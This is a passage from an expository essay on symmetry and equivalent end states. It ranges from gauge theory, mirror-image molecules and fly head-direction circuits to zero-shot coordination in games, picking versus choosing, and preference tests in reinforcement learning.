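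The same pairing works for a finite magnet if we reverse all its atoms at once, yet a large magnet keeps its direction. The magnet and the grid respond differently when we add a small tilt, an energy −hsᵢ at every point, and then increase their size. In a magnet, the effect of the tilt grows with size because the atoms switch together. On the grid, switching the convention at one point raises the energy by at most 2h, however many other points there are. The average of sᵢ is tanh(h/D). At h = 10⁻⁶ and D = 1, this is about 10⁻⁶ whether the grid has ten points or ten million. The average goes to zero as the tilt disappears, even if we make the grid infinite first.

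Known proofs use grids of separate points, whereas particle physics usually treats space as continuous. *Gauge symmetry breaking in gauge theories* (2011) says that some future continuous theory could be an exception, but that this is unlikely.

### The Higgs mechanism without a choice of angle

Textbooks often explain how the Higgs mechanism gives mass to some of the particles that carry forces by saying that the Higgs field settles at one point in the circular valley of a Mexican hat potential, which breaks the gauge symmetry. Massless ripples along the valley then combine with these particles, which become massive. But the choice of one angle in the valley cannot be a physical event, because a gauge transformation can change the angle by a different amount at each point in space. By Elitzur's theorem, the average of the field is zero unless we first fix a gauge convention.

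The mass doesn't depend on such a choice. Let the pair (x, y) have distance ρ from the center and angle θ, and let both vary along a line. Without a gauge field, changing the angle costs energy ½ρ²θ'² per unit length, where θ' is the rate of change along the line. A gauge field A turns this into

½ρ²(θ' − A)².

Let χ be an angle that may vary along the line. If we add χ to θ and its rate of change χ' to A, the difference θ' − A stays the same. In the valley ρ² is 2, so the energy per unit length is (θ' − A)². A nonzero difference adds energy even when it is uniform over a long distance, which gives the force carrier its mass. The calculation uses the distance from the center and a difference that doesn't depend on the gauge, so it doesn't need to single out a direction.

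Physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether any symmetry breaks in the Higgs mechanism. A common procedure uses a rule to select one description from each gauge family, which usually leaves a global symmetry. *Working towards a gauge-invariant description of the Higgs model* (2023) notes that no theorem forbids this remaining symmetry from breaking spontaneously, and identifies the Higgs mechanism with that break. *Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021) objects that whether the symmetry breaks then depends on which rule we choose, so the break cannot be a physical difference. *Global Gauge Symmetry Breaking in the Abelian Higgs Mechanism* (2025) compares an account in which a global gauge symmetry breaks with one in which none does. In the first account, the rewritten Higgs field still changes under global gauge transformations, so it is questionable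 whether that account should be called "gauge-invariant".

The circle of minima in the Mexican hat represents a single physical state if the symmetry is a local gauge symmetry, but its points can be different states if the symmetry is global, as it is for the direction of a magnet.

Even a gauge transformation can have visible effects if it acts on only part of a system. Greaves and Wallace discuss an experiment that splits an electron beam in two and later recombines the halves. A device in the upper path can shift the phase of the electron wave by θ. No measurement on the upper half alone reveals the shift, but where the halves meet with equal strength, the intensity is proportional to

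2 + 2 cos θ.

A 180-degree shift reduces it from 4 to 0. Greaves and Wallace treat this as analogous to Galileo's ship, where the upper half corresponds to the cabin and the lower half to the shore.

Katherine Brading and Harvey Brown reject this analogy. They agree that a symmetry has direct observable consequences only if it changes the whole and leaves the inside of the subsystem the same, the two conditions set out in *Holism as the significance of gauge symmetries* (2019). But they think only global symmetries of space and time can meet both. Greaves and Wallace reply that every theory with local symmetries also has global ones as a special case, so it cannot be true that all global symmetries have observable consequences and no local ones do. *Why gauge?* (2022) accepts parts of both analyses. To count end states, we therefore need to know whether a gauge symmetry acts on everything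 or only on a part.

### When two states might be one

Many philosophers hold that states related by a symmetry are the same state, and Greaves and Wallace assume this for the universe as a whole. Moving everything in the universe three meters to the left would not change the distance between any two things, so it seems odd to call the result a different universe.

Shamik Dasgupta argued in 2016 that this conclusion depends on what we can detect. If a symmetry leaves everything observable unchanged, we can never detect the features it alters, which gives us a reason to prefer a theory without them. He also argued that the definition of a symmetry must require appearances to stay the same, because a purely mathematical definition would lead us to treat too many states as the same. For example, the equations for a planet moving around a star have a hidden symmetry that turns a circular orbit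 into an elongated one with the same energy. An astronomer can easily distinguish these orbits, so the symmetry is no reason to treat them as one.

Neil Dewar distinguishes two ways of removing an unwanted difference. The first is to rewrite the theory using only quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged, such as replacing x with x². The second, which he calls sophistication, is to keep the original variables and treat models related by the symmetry as equivalent. Sophistication avoids having to find a full set of invariant quantities, which can be very hard for simulated fluids. Niels Martens and James Read object that merely declaring models equivalent doesn't explain what they have in common.

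These arguments support treating √2 and −√2 as the same state if we also reverse the sign in every program and record that uses the answer, but not if we change only the estimate. An end state almost always belongs to only part of the world, such as a ball, a molecule or a computer, and the symmetry of that part alone doesn't show that its matching end states are the same.

### Mirror-image molecules

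The two mirror-image forms of a molecule have the same melting point and the same energy, apart from a minute difference due to the weak nuclear force. They also react at the same rate if the other reactants and the solvent don't favor left or right. Bodies favor one side because their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. One form of a molecule may therefore fit into a pocket on a protein when the other doesn't, just as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove.

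Let E(m, p) be the energy of a molecule m in a pocket p, and let R be reflection in a mirror. Reflecting both the molecule and the pocket leaves the energy unchanged, so E(Rm, Rp) = E(m, p). But reflecting only the molecule gives E(Rm, p), which is usually different from E(m, p). By the subsystem test, m and Rm are then different states, even though they match as isolated molecules.

One form of carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway. Ordinary glucose and its mirror image both taste sweet, but the body can use only the ordinary form as fuel. The two forms of glucose could count as one end state of a chemical process if the goal is to sweeten tea, but not if it is to feed a patient.

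The surroundings can also convert the two forms into each other. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, is a mixture of both. Researchers have linked the defects mainly to one form, but giving patients only the other would not have made the drug safe, because each form turns into the other within hours in the body.

### A compass made of neurons

A fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons in its brain. In a ring attractor, nearby neurons excite one another while broader inhibition suppresses the rest, so activity gathers in a single bump. The bump can rest anywhere on the ring, and *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* explains that its position encodes an angle. If every part of the ring works the same way, all positions are equivalent, like the points in the valley of the Mexican hat.

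In the fruit fly, the bump moves around a doughnut-shaped region called the ellipsoid body as the animal turns. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* reports that the bump stays in place when the fly stops and follows the fly's turns even in darkness. According to *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, a second population of neurons signals how fast the fly is turning and moves the bump to match.

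In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and co-authors ran an experiment much like overwriting Flint's estimate with a debugger. They held the heads of flying flies in place and used light to activate neurons at another position on the ring. The old bump disappeared and a new one formed, which remained and kept moving normally after they switched off the light. The circuit therefore restores the bump's shape but not its position, so by Flint's perturbation test, the target is the whole ring of positions.

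A fly's compass would be useless if its bump of activity settled at an arbitrary position. If we divide the ring into 16 sectors, the bump's position carries up to 4 bits of information about the fly's heading. A quotient that treats all positions as one removes this information and leaves only the fact that there is a bump. Because all positions are equally stable, the ring can store any angle, but noise can also move the bump and corrupt the stored angle.

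The subsystem test shows that the bump's position has meaning only in relation to the rest of the fly and the world. If we rotate the bump by 90 degrees and leave everything else alone, a fly that steers by it heads in the wrong direction. If we also rotate the connections through which the bump receives landmarks and guides steering, the fly behaves as before. In mammals, the neurons that track head direction can all shift their preferred directions together when an animal moves to a new setting, as *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes.

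The fly's ring may not be perfectly uniform. *In silico Interrogation of Insect Central Complex Suggests Computational Roles* cites jumps of the bump in recordings by Kim and others, and considers a model with a finite number of separate stable states. Such a circuit would store the heading less precisely, but its end states would still carry information because they differ in position.

### Nine levers that pay the same

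In a coordination problem, the surroundings include another decision maker. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which you and a stranger each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If you choose the same lever, you both get its points. Otherwise, you get nothing. If the levers look identical and are worth 1 point each, the best you can do is choose at random, which gives an expected score of 1/10.

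Now let one lever pay only 0.9. If both players choose at random among the nine levers that still pay 1, they match with probability 1/9, so they can expect 9 · (1/9)² · 1 = 1/9, or about 0.11 points. If both choose the odd lever, they are certain to get 0.9. Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each player chooses the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the expected score is

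0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9,

which is highest at q = 1. The odd lever would remain the better choice for the pair even if it paid only 0.12.

The nine equal levers can be reordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, of which 8! = 40,320 leave a given lever in place, so each belongs to a family of nine copies. The 0.9 lever has no other copies. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) likewise notes that players who must treat equivalent levers alike both end up choosing the 0.9 lever.

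Each of the nine levers is as good as the others, but a player who picks just any of them will fail to match the stranger eight times out of nine. As with the ship and the shore, the result depends on the relation between the two choices. Swapping two levers for both players leaves the score unchanged, but swapping them for only one player can reduce it from 1 to 0.

A program usually learns such games through self-play, in which it controls both players during training. It then settles on one of the nine levers and scores 1 with itself, but another training run usually settles on a different lever. Hu and colleagues call success with a partner from separate training zero-shot coordination, and propose a training method called Other-Play. If π₁ and π₂ are the strategies of the two players and J is the expected score, Other-Play maximizes

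the average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In every training round, each player sees its own randomly relabeled version of the game. Trying to agree on one of the nine levers then earns only 1/9 on average, so the players learn to choose the odd lever. Other-Play works here only if the stranger follows the same reasoning. A stranger trained by self-play never chooses the odd lever, so the best response is to guess which of the nine it will choose.

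Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and exchange limited hints about color and number. The highest score is 25. The five colors are interchangeable, which gives 120 symmetries, and separate training runs often attach different secret meanings to color hints. The researchers trained 12 networks with each of four methods and paired them:

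| Training method | Score with itself | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column are almost equal, so a network's score when playing with itself doesn't indicate how well it will do with another partner. The extra task, predicting whether a card is playable, also reduced secret conventions, although it doesn't use the symmetry. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. On identical decks, the Other-Play program did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary.

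### Equally good conventions that are not copies

Other-Play removes disagreements about copies, but equally good strategies can also exist that no symmetry connects. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, players gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other did. The levers have no labels, so the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

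The players can expect 0 points from the first round. Half the time they match, and if both then repeat their choices, they gain a point in the second round. Otherwise they choose at random again, so the expected total is 0.5. The total is the same if both switch after a match, but it is −0.5 if one repeats and the other switches. Relabeling the levers never turns "repeat" into "switch", so the two conventions aren't copies of each other. Other-Play rates them equally and learned each about equally often in separate runs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a similar problem may explain why, in Hanabi, a gap of more than 8 points remained between the second method's scores with itself and with partners.

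Their remedy is to rank the equally good strategies with a tie-breaking rule. Each player trains up to 32 strategies, and a neural network with fixed random weights assigns a number to each possible course of the game. The player then keeps the strategy with the highest average number. Players who use the same random weights tend to choose the same convention. The researchers prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is the best possible solution when players can share an algorithm but not labels. In their experiments, it scored close to the maximum.

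Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless find this tie-breaking rule unsatisfactory. The players can coordinate only because they agreed on the random weights in advance, and zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid such arbitrary agreements. A preference for simple strategies could favor "repeat" less arbitrarily, but this doesn't always help. In a second game, the players have different roles, and one of them can move to the other's lever after a mismatch. Other-Play always assigns this move to one player, but if two strangers assign it differently, both move or neither does, and they miss each other again. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer that both players choose at random after a mismatch, but Other-Play never learns this strategy, so no tie-breaking rule can select it. They propose letting players agree on general ideas but not on details such as code or random seeds, although they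 admit that this boundary is vague.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much such details matter for Other-Play in the cooperative game Yokai. They created 22 versions of the training program and kept the 11 whose agents played well enough with copies of themselves. Partners from the same version scored 4.89 on average, and partners from different versions scored 4.85, so the details made no meaningful difference. But all the versions were variations on one basic algorithm, and the result covers only one game.

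Another approach, from *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025), uses a larger group of symmetries. This group includes transformations that change the rules of a game but turn its best strategies into other best strategies. For example, two joint actions may lead to the same total reward, but one gives it sooner. Swapping them isn't a symmetry of the rules, but players still have to agree on one. *Expected Return Symmetries* reports better coordination with the larger group than with relabelings alone. The group must not be too large, however, because if it contains every possible transformation of strategies, players have to prepare for partners who play badly. If it contains only the identity, Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play.

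Coordination can also improve without explicit use of symmetries. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes a program that reads the game as text. It learned through self-play alone, but played about as well with separately trained versions as with itself. The researchers conclude that a suitable representation of the game can handle symmetries implicitly.

### When the labels have meaning

People often coordinate by using the labels that the lever game leaves out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people should meet in New York if they hadn't agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. Such a focal point breaks the symmetry as a tilt in the landscape would, but only if it favors the same choice for both people.

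*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs built on large language models can do this. In one game, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off as a signal. The second player sees the light and guesses the animal, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and show the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, but players who choose between them independently at random average 0 points from guessing.

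Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog, and each model described its own choice in its reasoning as the usual or natural one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of trials. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5 percent of trials and turned the light on in all the others, whichever animal it saw, so its signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution in the original game. More capable models don't reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

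Labels sometimes solve the problem. In another game with two equally good conventions, programs written by language models almost always coordinated by matching letters and numbers in order, A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores labels can only get a safe but lower reward. Alphabetical order is unreliable between strangers, though, because it can depend on their language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. Labels can also conflict with rewards. When one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest and another had a big red arrow, different models chose different levers.

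Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. With it, the models consistently removed the wall in the cat and dog game. But in games where partners could have established a convention while playing, the instruction made them keep choosing the safe option.

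## Preferences, picking and commitment

Whether an agent prefers one end state to its copy depends on how the agent evaluates them. A fair coin is as symmetric as the square-root problem, but someone who has bet on heads still cares how it lands. A carpenter who needs the diagonal of a one-meter square can use √2 but not −√2, although the program's update rule treats the two alike.

The dynamics is symmetric when f(gx) = g f(x), and an agent's evaluation is symmetric when u(gx) = u(x), where u(x) is the value the agent places on the state x. Either condition can hold without the other. The carpenter has symmetric dynamics but a one-sided evaluation. Someone who only wants to square the answer has a symmetric evaluation, even if a tilt in the landscape makes one root more likely. An agent's preference shows up in the dynamics only if the dynamics includes the agent and the agent acts on that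 preference. If the carpenter removes every minus sign, the program and the carpenter together no longer have the sign symmetry.

Suppose we know only that a symmetry g preserves the agent's ranking, so that x is better than y exactly when gx is better than gy. An agent that preferred √2 to −√2 would then also have to prefer −√2 to √2, which is impossible. The same argument covers any finite symmetry group, because repeating a symmetry eventually leads back to the start. It fails on the endless table, where every shift preserves the ranking of an agent that always wants the ball further to the right, but the agent isn't indifferent between any two resting places. Even for the two roots, the argument shows only that the agent prefers neither. It may rank them equally or be unable to compare them.

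### Picking without a reason

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser studied selection between equally preferred options in "Picking and Choosing", published in *Rationality, Choice, and Morality*, a 1977 special issue of Social Research. Theories of choice usually start from a preference relation that leaves some pairs unranked, then add indifference to complete it. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser call their paper "a plea not to be indifferent to indifference". By the definition the legal scholar Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take. When our preferences are symmetrical and we take something anyway, we pick.

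Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of candies that look identical, where you may take only one and would rather have one than none. Ulatowski's *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* uses the same conditions to define Buridan's problem: the agent can have only one option, prefers neither, and prefers having one to having none. Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice needs a reason. We can accept this and still take a candy if we distinguish picking from choosing. We have a reason to take a candy but no reason to prefer a particular one, so we pick one rather than choose it.

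Lamport's version of the puzzle is about whether a mechanism can always decide in time. This section is about whether the decision can be rational. *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass* draws the usual conclusion that it can, even without a stronger reason for one action than for the other. Most philosophers don't think the same is true of beliefs. If we see a ball balanced on the ridge between two valleys, we may bet on either valley, but we have no grounds to believe that the ball will end up in the left one. The paper traces this contrast to a difference between rational intentions and rational actions, and denies that practical and theoretical rationality differ as deeply as the contrast suggests.

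Picking need not be trivial. A skydiver who takes one of two identical parachutes picks it, even though a great deal depends on having one. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone also distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, following a brute desire and tossing a coin. If someone with two candies in front of them decides to follow a coin toss, they have a reason to take the candy it indicates, and if they have a hunch that the left one tastes better, they are not quite indifferent.

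Picking can be regular. A person who always takes the candy nearest to the right hand may still be indifferent between the candies, and Flint's program always returns √2 only because of where it starts. A record of what an agent selects therefore does not suffice to show a preference.

### What a commitment narrows

An agent that has picked an option often sticks with it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, notes that people plan in advance and sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options. The plan then guides their later conduct in a way that their desires and beliefs alone would not. Ulatowski discusses Bratman's example of two equally good bookstores, which Bratman used against Donald Davidson's theory of intention. If intending to visit a store required judging it better than the other, a shopper who found them equally good could not intend to visit either. Bratman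 instead treats an intention as a distinct state of mind. Ulatowski objects that plans don't solve Buridan's problem either, because the shopper must settle on a store before a plan to visit it can guide them.

A plan helps because other arrangements can build on it. A shopper who has picked the store on the left can ask a friend to meet there. Rational intentions must also be consistent with each other. I can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today even if I know I can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

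Picking repeatedly can waste time. Suppose the two stores are 10 steps away in opposite directions. A shopper who picks once arrives after 10 steps, while one who picks a direction at random before every step needs 100 steps on average. The shopper doesn't strictly need a plan to avoid this, because after one step the stores are 9 and 11 steps away, which is a reason to keep going. But promising to meet a friend at one of the stores doesn't bring that store closer, so the shopper then needs a plan to stick to the pick.

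We can test whether the shopper's goal has narrowed, or only the plan, by closing the store on the left. If the shopper walks to the other store and is equally satisfied, the goal was still to visit either one. A shopper who instead waits outside until the first store reopens must have some further reason to want that one.

Bratman uses a pair of video games to show how an agent can aim at each of two matching targets without intending to hit either one in particular. A player steers one missile with each hand, knowing that the games are linked so that only one target can be hit. Hitting either target earns a reward, and both games are difficult, so it makes sense to try both. Bratman argues that if the player hits target 1, the player hits it intentionally but cannot rationally have intended to hit it. If the player had intended to hit target 1, then by symmetry the player would also have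 intended to hit target 2, and the two intentions couldn't both succeed.

He contrasts this with weaker cases, such as firing one shot at two targets close together in the hope of hitting one. In the linked games, the player guides one hand by watching target 1 and stops on seeing that target hit. If the machine reported only that some target had been hit, it would be more plausible that the player intentionally hit one of the two. Flint's program is closer to these weaker cases because it stops at either root. A program that measured its distance from √2 and stopped only there would be aiming at √2 in particular.

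### Would the agent pay to switch?

A payment test measures how much an agent cares which copy it has. Suppose the agent has one root and we offer it money to switch to the other. Let d be the extra value it places on √2 over −√2, and c the cost of switching. The smallest payment that makes the agent switch is c + d if it starts at √2 and c − d if it starts at −√2. A negative number means the agent would pay us.

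| Agent | To leave √2 | To leave −√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, free switching | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent, switching costs 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Values √2 more by 5, free switching | 5 | −5 |
| Values √2 more by 2, switching costs 5 | 7 | 3 |

The second and third agents behave identically when they start at √2. Both refuse a payment of 4 to leave, but only the third prefers √2. To tell them apart, we have to find the smallest payment each agent would accept to leave √2 and the smallest it would accept to leave −√2. Half the sum of the two payments is the switching cost, and half their difference is the strength of the preference. Hysteresis in the square-root landscape acts like a pure switching cost, because leaving either well takes an equally strong tilt.

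The same test applies to the bookstores. Before making any arrangement, the shopper would have switched stores for nothing. After arranging to meet a friend at the left store, the shopper might want 5 dollars to go to the right one instead. If the shopper would have wanted the same amount after the opposite arrangement, only the plan has changed.

The test becomes harder to interpret when the selection changes the agent. Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for big personal decisions that transform someone's beliefs and values and are very hard or impossible to reverse. She distinguishes opting from picking, but someone who picks between two equally attractive careers may also grow attached to the one they take. If this attachment is worth a, the person demands c + a to leave either career. The two payments are still equal, so they reveal no preference for one career as such, but they don't separate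 the attachment from the cost of switching. If the attachment is strong enough, the person may rank the careers differently depending on which one they took, and the two offers then no longer test the same preferences.

### Would a small improvement tip the selection?

The second test adds a small bonus to one option before the agent selects. If A and B are exactly equal in value, even a tiny bonus on A makes A better, so an indifferent agent should take whichever option has the bonus.

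An agent that cannot compare two options may respond differently from one that is indifferent between them. Ullmann-Margalit mentions someone talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. Suppose this person rates careers separately for music and science, and calls one better only if it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. The pianist's career scores 9 for music and 1 for science, and the mathematician's scores 1 and 9, so neither is better. Raising the pianist's music score to 9.1 doesn't change that. If the person had been indifferent, the increase would have made them prefer the pianist's career, so the two careers are incomparable in their ranking rather than equally good.

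Swapping the two scales turns each career into the other and preserves the ranking, so even a symmetric evaluation doesn't guarantee indifference. Indifference is much more plausible for identical candies, or for two roots that someone will only square, because there are no competing strengths to weigh.

| Agent | Small bonus on A | Small bonus on B |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Takes A | Takes B |
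| Prefers A by more than the bonus | Takes A | Takes A |
| Cannot compare them | May take either | May take either |
| Indifferent, but has already picked A | Keeps A | Keeps A if switching costs more than the bonus |

The last row shows that a switching cost can look like a preference here too, so the test works best before the agent commits. The test also needs repeated trials, because an agent that cannot compare the options may take the improved one by chance. If it picks evenly at random each time, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking the improved option in all ten of ten trials. The agent must also notice the bonus, since someone who ignores a one-cent difference could wrongly appear unable to compare the options.

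Gradient descent does badly on this test because a run that starts at −1 still ends near −√2 when the function is tilted slightly to favour √2. A honeybee swarm likewise keeps to the site it has chosen. The program never compares the minima, so its failure to move to the better one doesn't show that it prefers the worse one or that the two are incomparable.

Incomparability also affects whether picking seems acceptable. In the hard cases that *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* discusses, there are reasons for each option, but they don't settle which one to choose, and picking arbitrarily seems wrong. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that rational choice theory cannot account for this kind of difficulty. If the aim is to maximize one value, the only difficulty in choosing is calculation. The formal models in the next few paragraphs share this feature because they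 give every outcome a single number, so two outcomes are tied whenever neither is better.

### Merging matching states and actions

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, in which later rewards often count for less.

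A symmetry of such a process may change the actions as well as the states. Mahajan and Tulabandhula (2017), in *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, use a grid with five columns. Reflection moves square (x, y) to (6 − x, y) and exchanges east and west, so going east from (2, 1) matches going west from (4, 1). Their definition requires a symmetry to preserve both transition probabilities and rewards.

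Preferences enter through the second requirement. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for reaching either bottom corner of the grid. Reflection is then a symmetry of the whole problem. If the agent earns only 0.9 points at one corner, it can still move in the same ways, but the corners are no longer equivalent.

When both requirements hold, we can merge matching pairs of states and actions into a smaller decision process. The map from the original process to the smaller one is an MDP homomorphism. It must preserve rewards, and the probability of reaching a merged state must equal the total probability of reaching the original states it contains. In the example with equal corners, the 25 squares reduce to 15, since the five in the middle column match only themselves. The 100 pairs of squares and moves reduce to 55, because east and west also match in the middle column.

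*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an optimal policy for the smaller process yields one for the original. Its bounds on the number of attempts needed to find a good policy also fall, because there is less to learn. The bounds are divided by the sizes of the orbits, which is exact only if the orbits are equally large. Here, that division would give 12.5 squares instead of 15.

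Mahajan and Tulabandhula's program detects symmetries that the agent isn't given in advance. It looks for pairs of states and actions that lead to similar sequences of rewards, then trains a network to give those pairs similar values. In one grid experiment, it found the optimal policy after about 37 episodes, compared with 136 without symmetry information. Unrelated pairs can look alike when rewards rarely vary, so Mahajan and Tulabandhula add intermediate rewards that help distinguish them.

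The agent still needs the label to act. In the smaller process, the instruction might be "go towards the nearer corner". This means west on the left side of the original grid and east on the right side. In the middle column, both directions are equally good, and the agent has to pick one.

### Which rewards express the same goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Several reward functions usually fit, and some of them differ only in how they express the same preferences. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. For any positive number α and any constant k, the rewards R and

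αR + k

are equivalent in this sense. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states therefore express the same goal as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh use the second version, in which the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1, as the standard form.

Let the three numbers in a reward function now stand for √2, −√2 and everything else. The functions (1, 1, 0) and (4, 4, 3) express one goal, to reach either root, and that goal ranks the two outcomes equally. By contrast, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) express two different goals. Changing the sign of x turns one goal into the other, but an agent with the first would pay to leave −√2 and an agent with the second would pay to stay. The first pair consists of two descriptions of one set of preferences. The equality of the two roots in (1, 1, 0) is a fact about the preferences themselves, and choosing different units cannot remove it. (It is also what makes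 both roots count as targets in a measure of optimization that allows ties.)

Two reward functions can be equivalent, in the sense that they have the same optimal policies, even if only one of them looks symmetric. Mahajan and Tulabandhula use a known result that adding γΘ(s′) − Θ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change the optimal policy, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step and Θ is any function of the state. Without discounting, for example, the agent could get a bonus of 5 for entering a square on the left of the grid and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. The rewards would no longer be mirror images, but the best routes to the two corners would stay the same. To decide whether a goal is symmetric, we therefore have to check whether reflecting the reward function gives an equivalent one, even if the numbers differ.

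A single environment may also fail to separate different goals. If an agent starts near √2 and goes there, its reward could be (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 0). Blocking the way to √2 would help to distinguish them. Amin and Singh give a similar example in which an agent always goes to a square x. Another square, y, might also be rewarding, and a second maze can reveal this. In that maze, x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y. If it stays where it arrives and its discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as x, so the difference in distance puts a bound on their relative value, as a price does in a payment test.

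An experimenter who can design any environment can test this more directly by letting the agent stay in a state s or move to a state t, and giving it the same options at t. Staying at s shows only that s is at least as good as t. If the agent also stays at t, the two are equally good. An indifferent agent might instead stay at s and leave t, which would look like a preference for s. Amin and Singh therefore also offer gambles between the best and the worst state, and adjust the odds until they find the value of each state. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

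No experiment can rule out that the agent has the same reward everywhere, because every behavior would then be optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that inferring preferences from behavior depends on a model of how preferences lead to behavior. People don't follow any of the simple models exactly, so an observer using a wrong model could mistake a habit of picking the same side for a preference.

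### Equal values, opposite actions

Programs that pursue many goals often compress the description of each goal, and they can merge goals that should be kept separate. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies programs with two levels, in which the upper level proposes a nearby subgoal and the lower level chooses actions to reach it. Many such programs learn a compressed description of the subgoal by predicting its value, a measure of how quickly the program can reach it.

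Their simplest example is an agent on the integer line that can move one step left or right. It loses 1 point at each step until it reaches its goal g. With a discount factor γ, the best possible value from position s is

V = −(1 − γ^|s − g|)/(1 − γ).

The value depends only on the distance, so the goals s + 1 and s − 1 both have value −1, but the first requires a step to the right and the second a step to the left. A description that keeps only |s − g| determines the value exactly but not the direction. If both goals are equally likely, the lower level then has only an even chance of taking the correct first step. Keeping the signed difference s − g provides the missing direction.

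Hyeon and colleagues call a description Z action-sufficient if knowing the full goal G would provide no further information about the optimal action A, once the state S and Z are known:

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0.

In the example with distance alone, this quantity is 1 bit, the left-or-right label. With the signed difference, it is 0. They prove that a description can preserve the value exactly without being action-sufficient.

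They tested this in a 4 × 4 grid where an agent moves two colored cubes. The grid is small enough to compute the information exactly. Success depended much more on whether a description preserved the information needed to act than on whether it preserved the value. A description that kept only the directions to the target worked well, although it discarded the distances.

On larger simulated tasks, learning descriptions while training the lower level to act, rather than from values, raised the success rate from 26 to 42 percent with two cubes and from 1 to 28 percent with four. Keeping the complete subgoal gave only 27 percent with two cubes, because irrelevant details made subgoals harder for the upper level to predict. The advantage of learning descriptions through acting holds within this family of two-level programs, but a simpler method without subgoals reached 69 percent with two cubes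 and only 1 percent with four.

In these experiments, V(s, s + 1) and V(s, s − 1) are equal because the two assignments are equally easy, not because the agent is indifferent between them; if it is told to go right, it fails by going left. An agent whose single goal is to reach either neighbor could step in either direction, so its goal can be described without a left or right label. But if the two targets are 10 steps away and its upper level picks the one on the right, the lower level must receive that label to take the first step.
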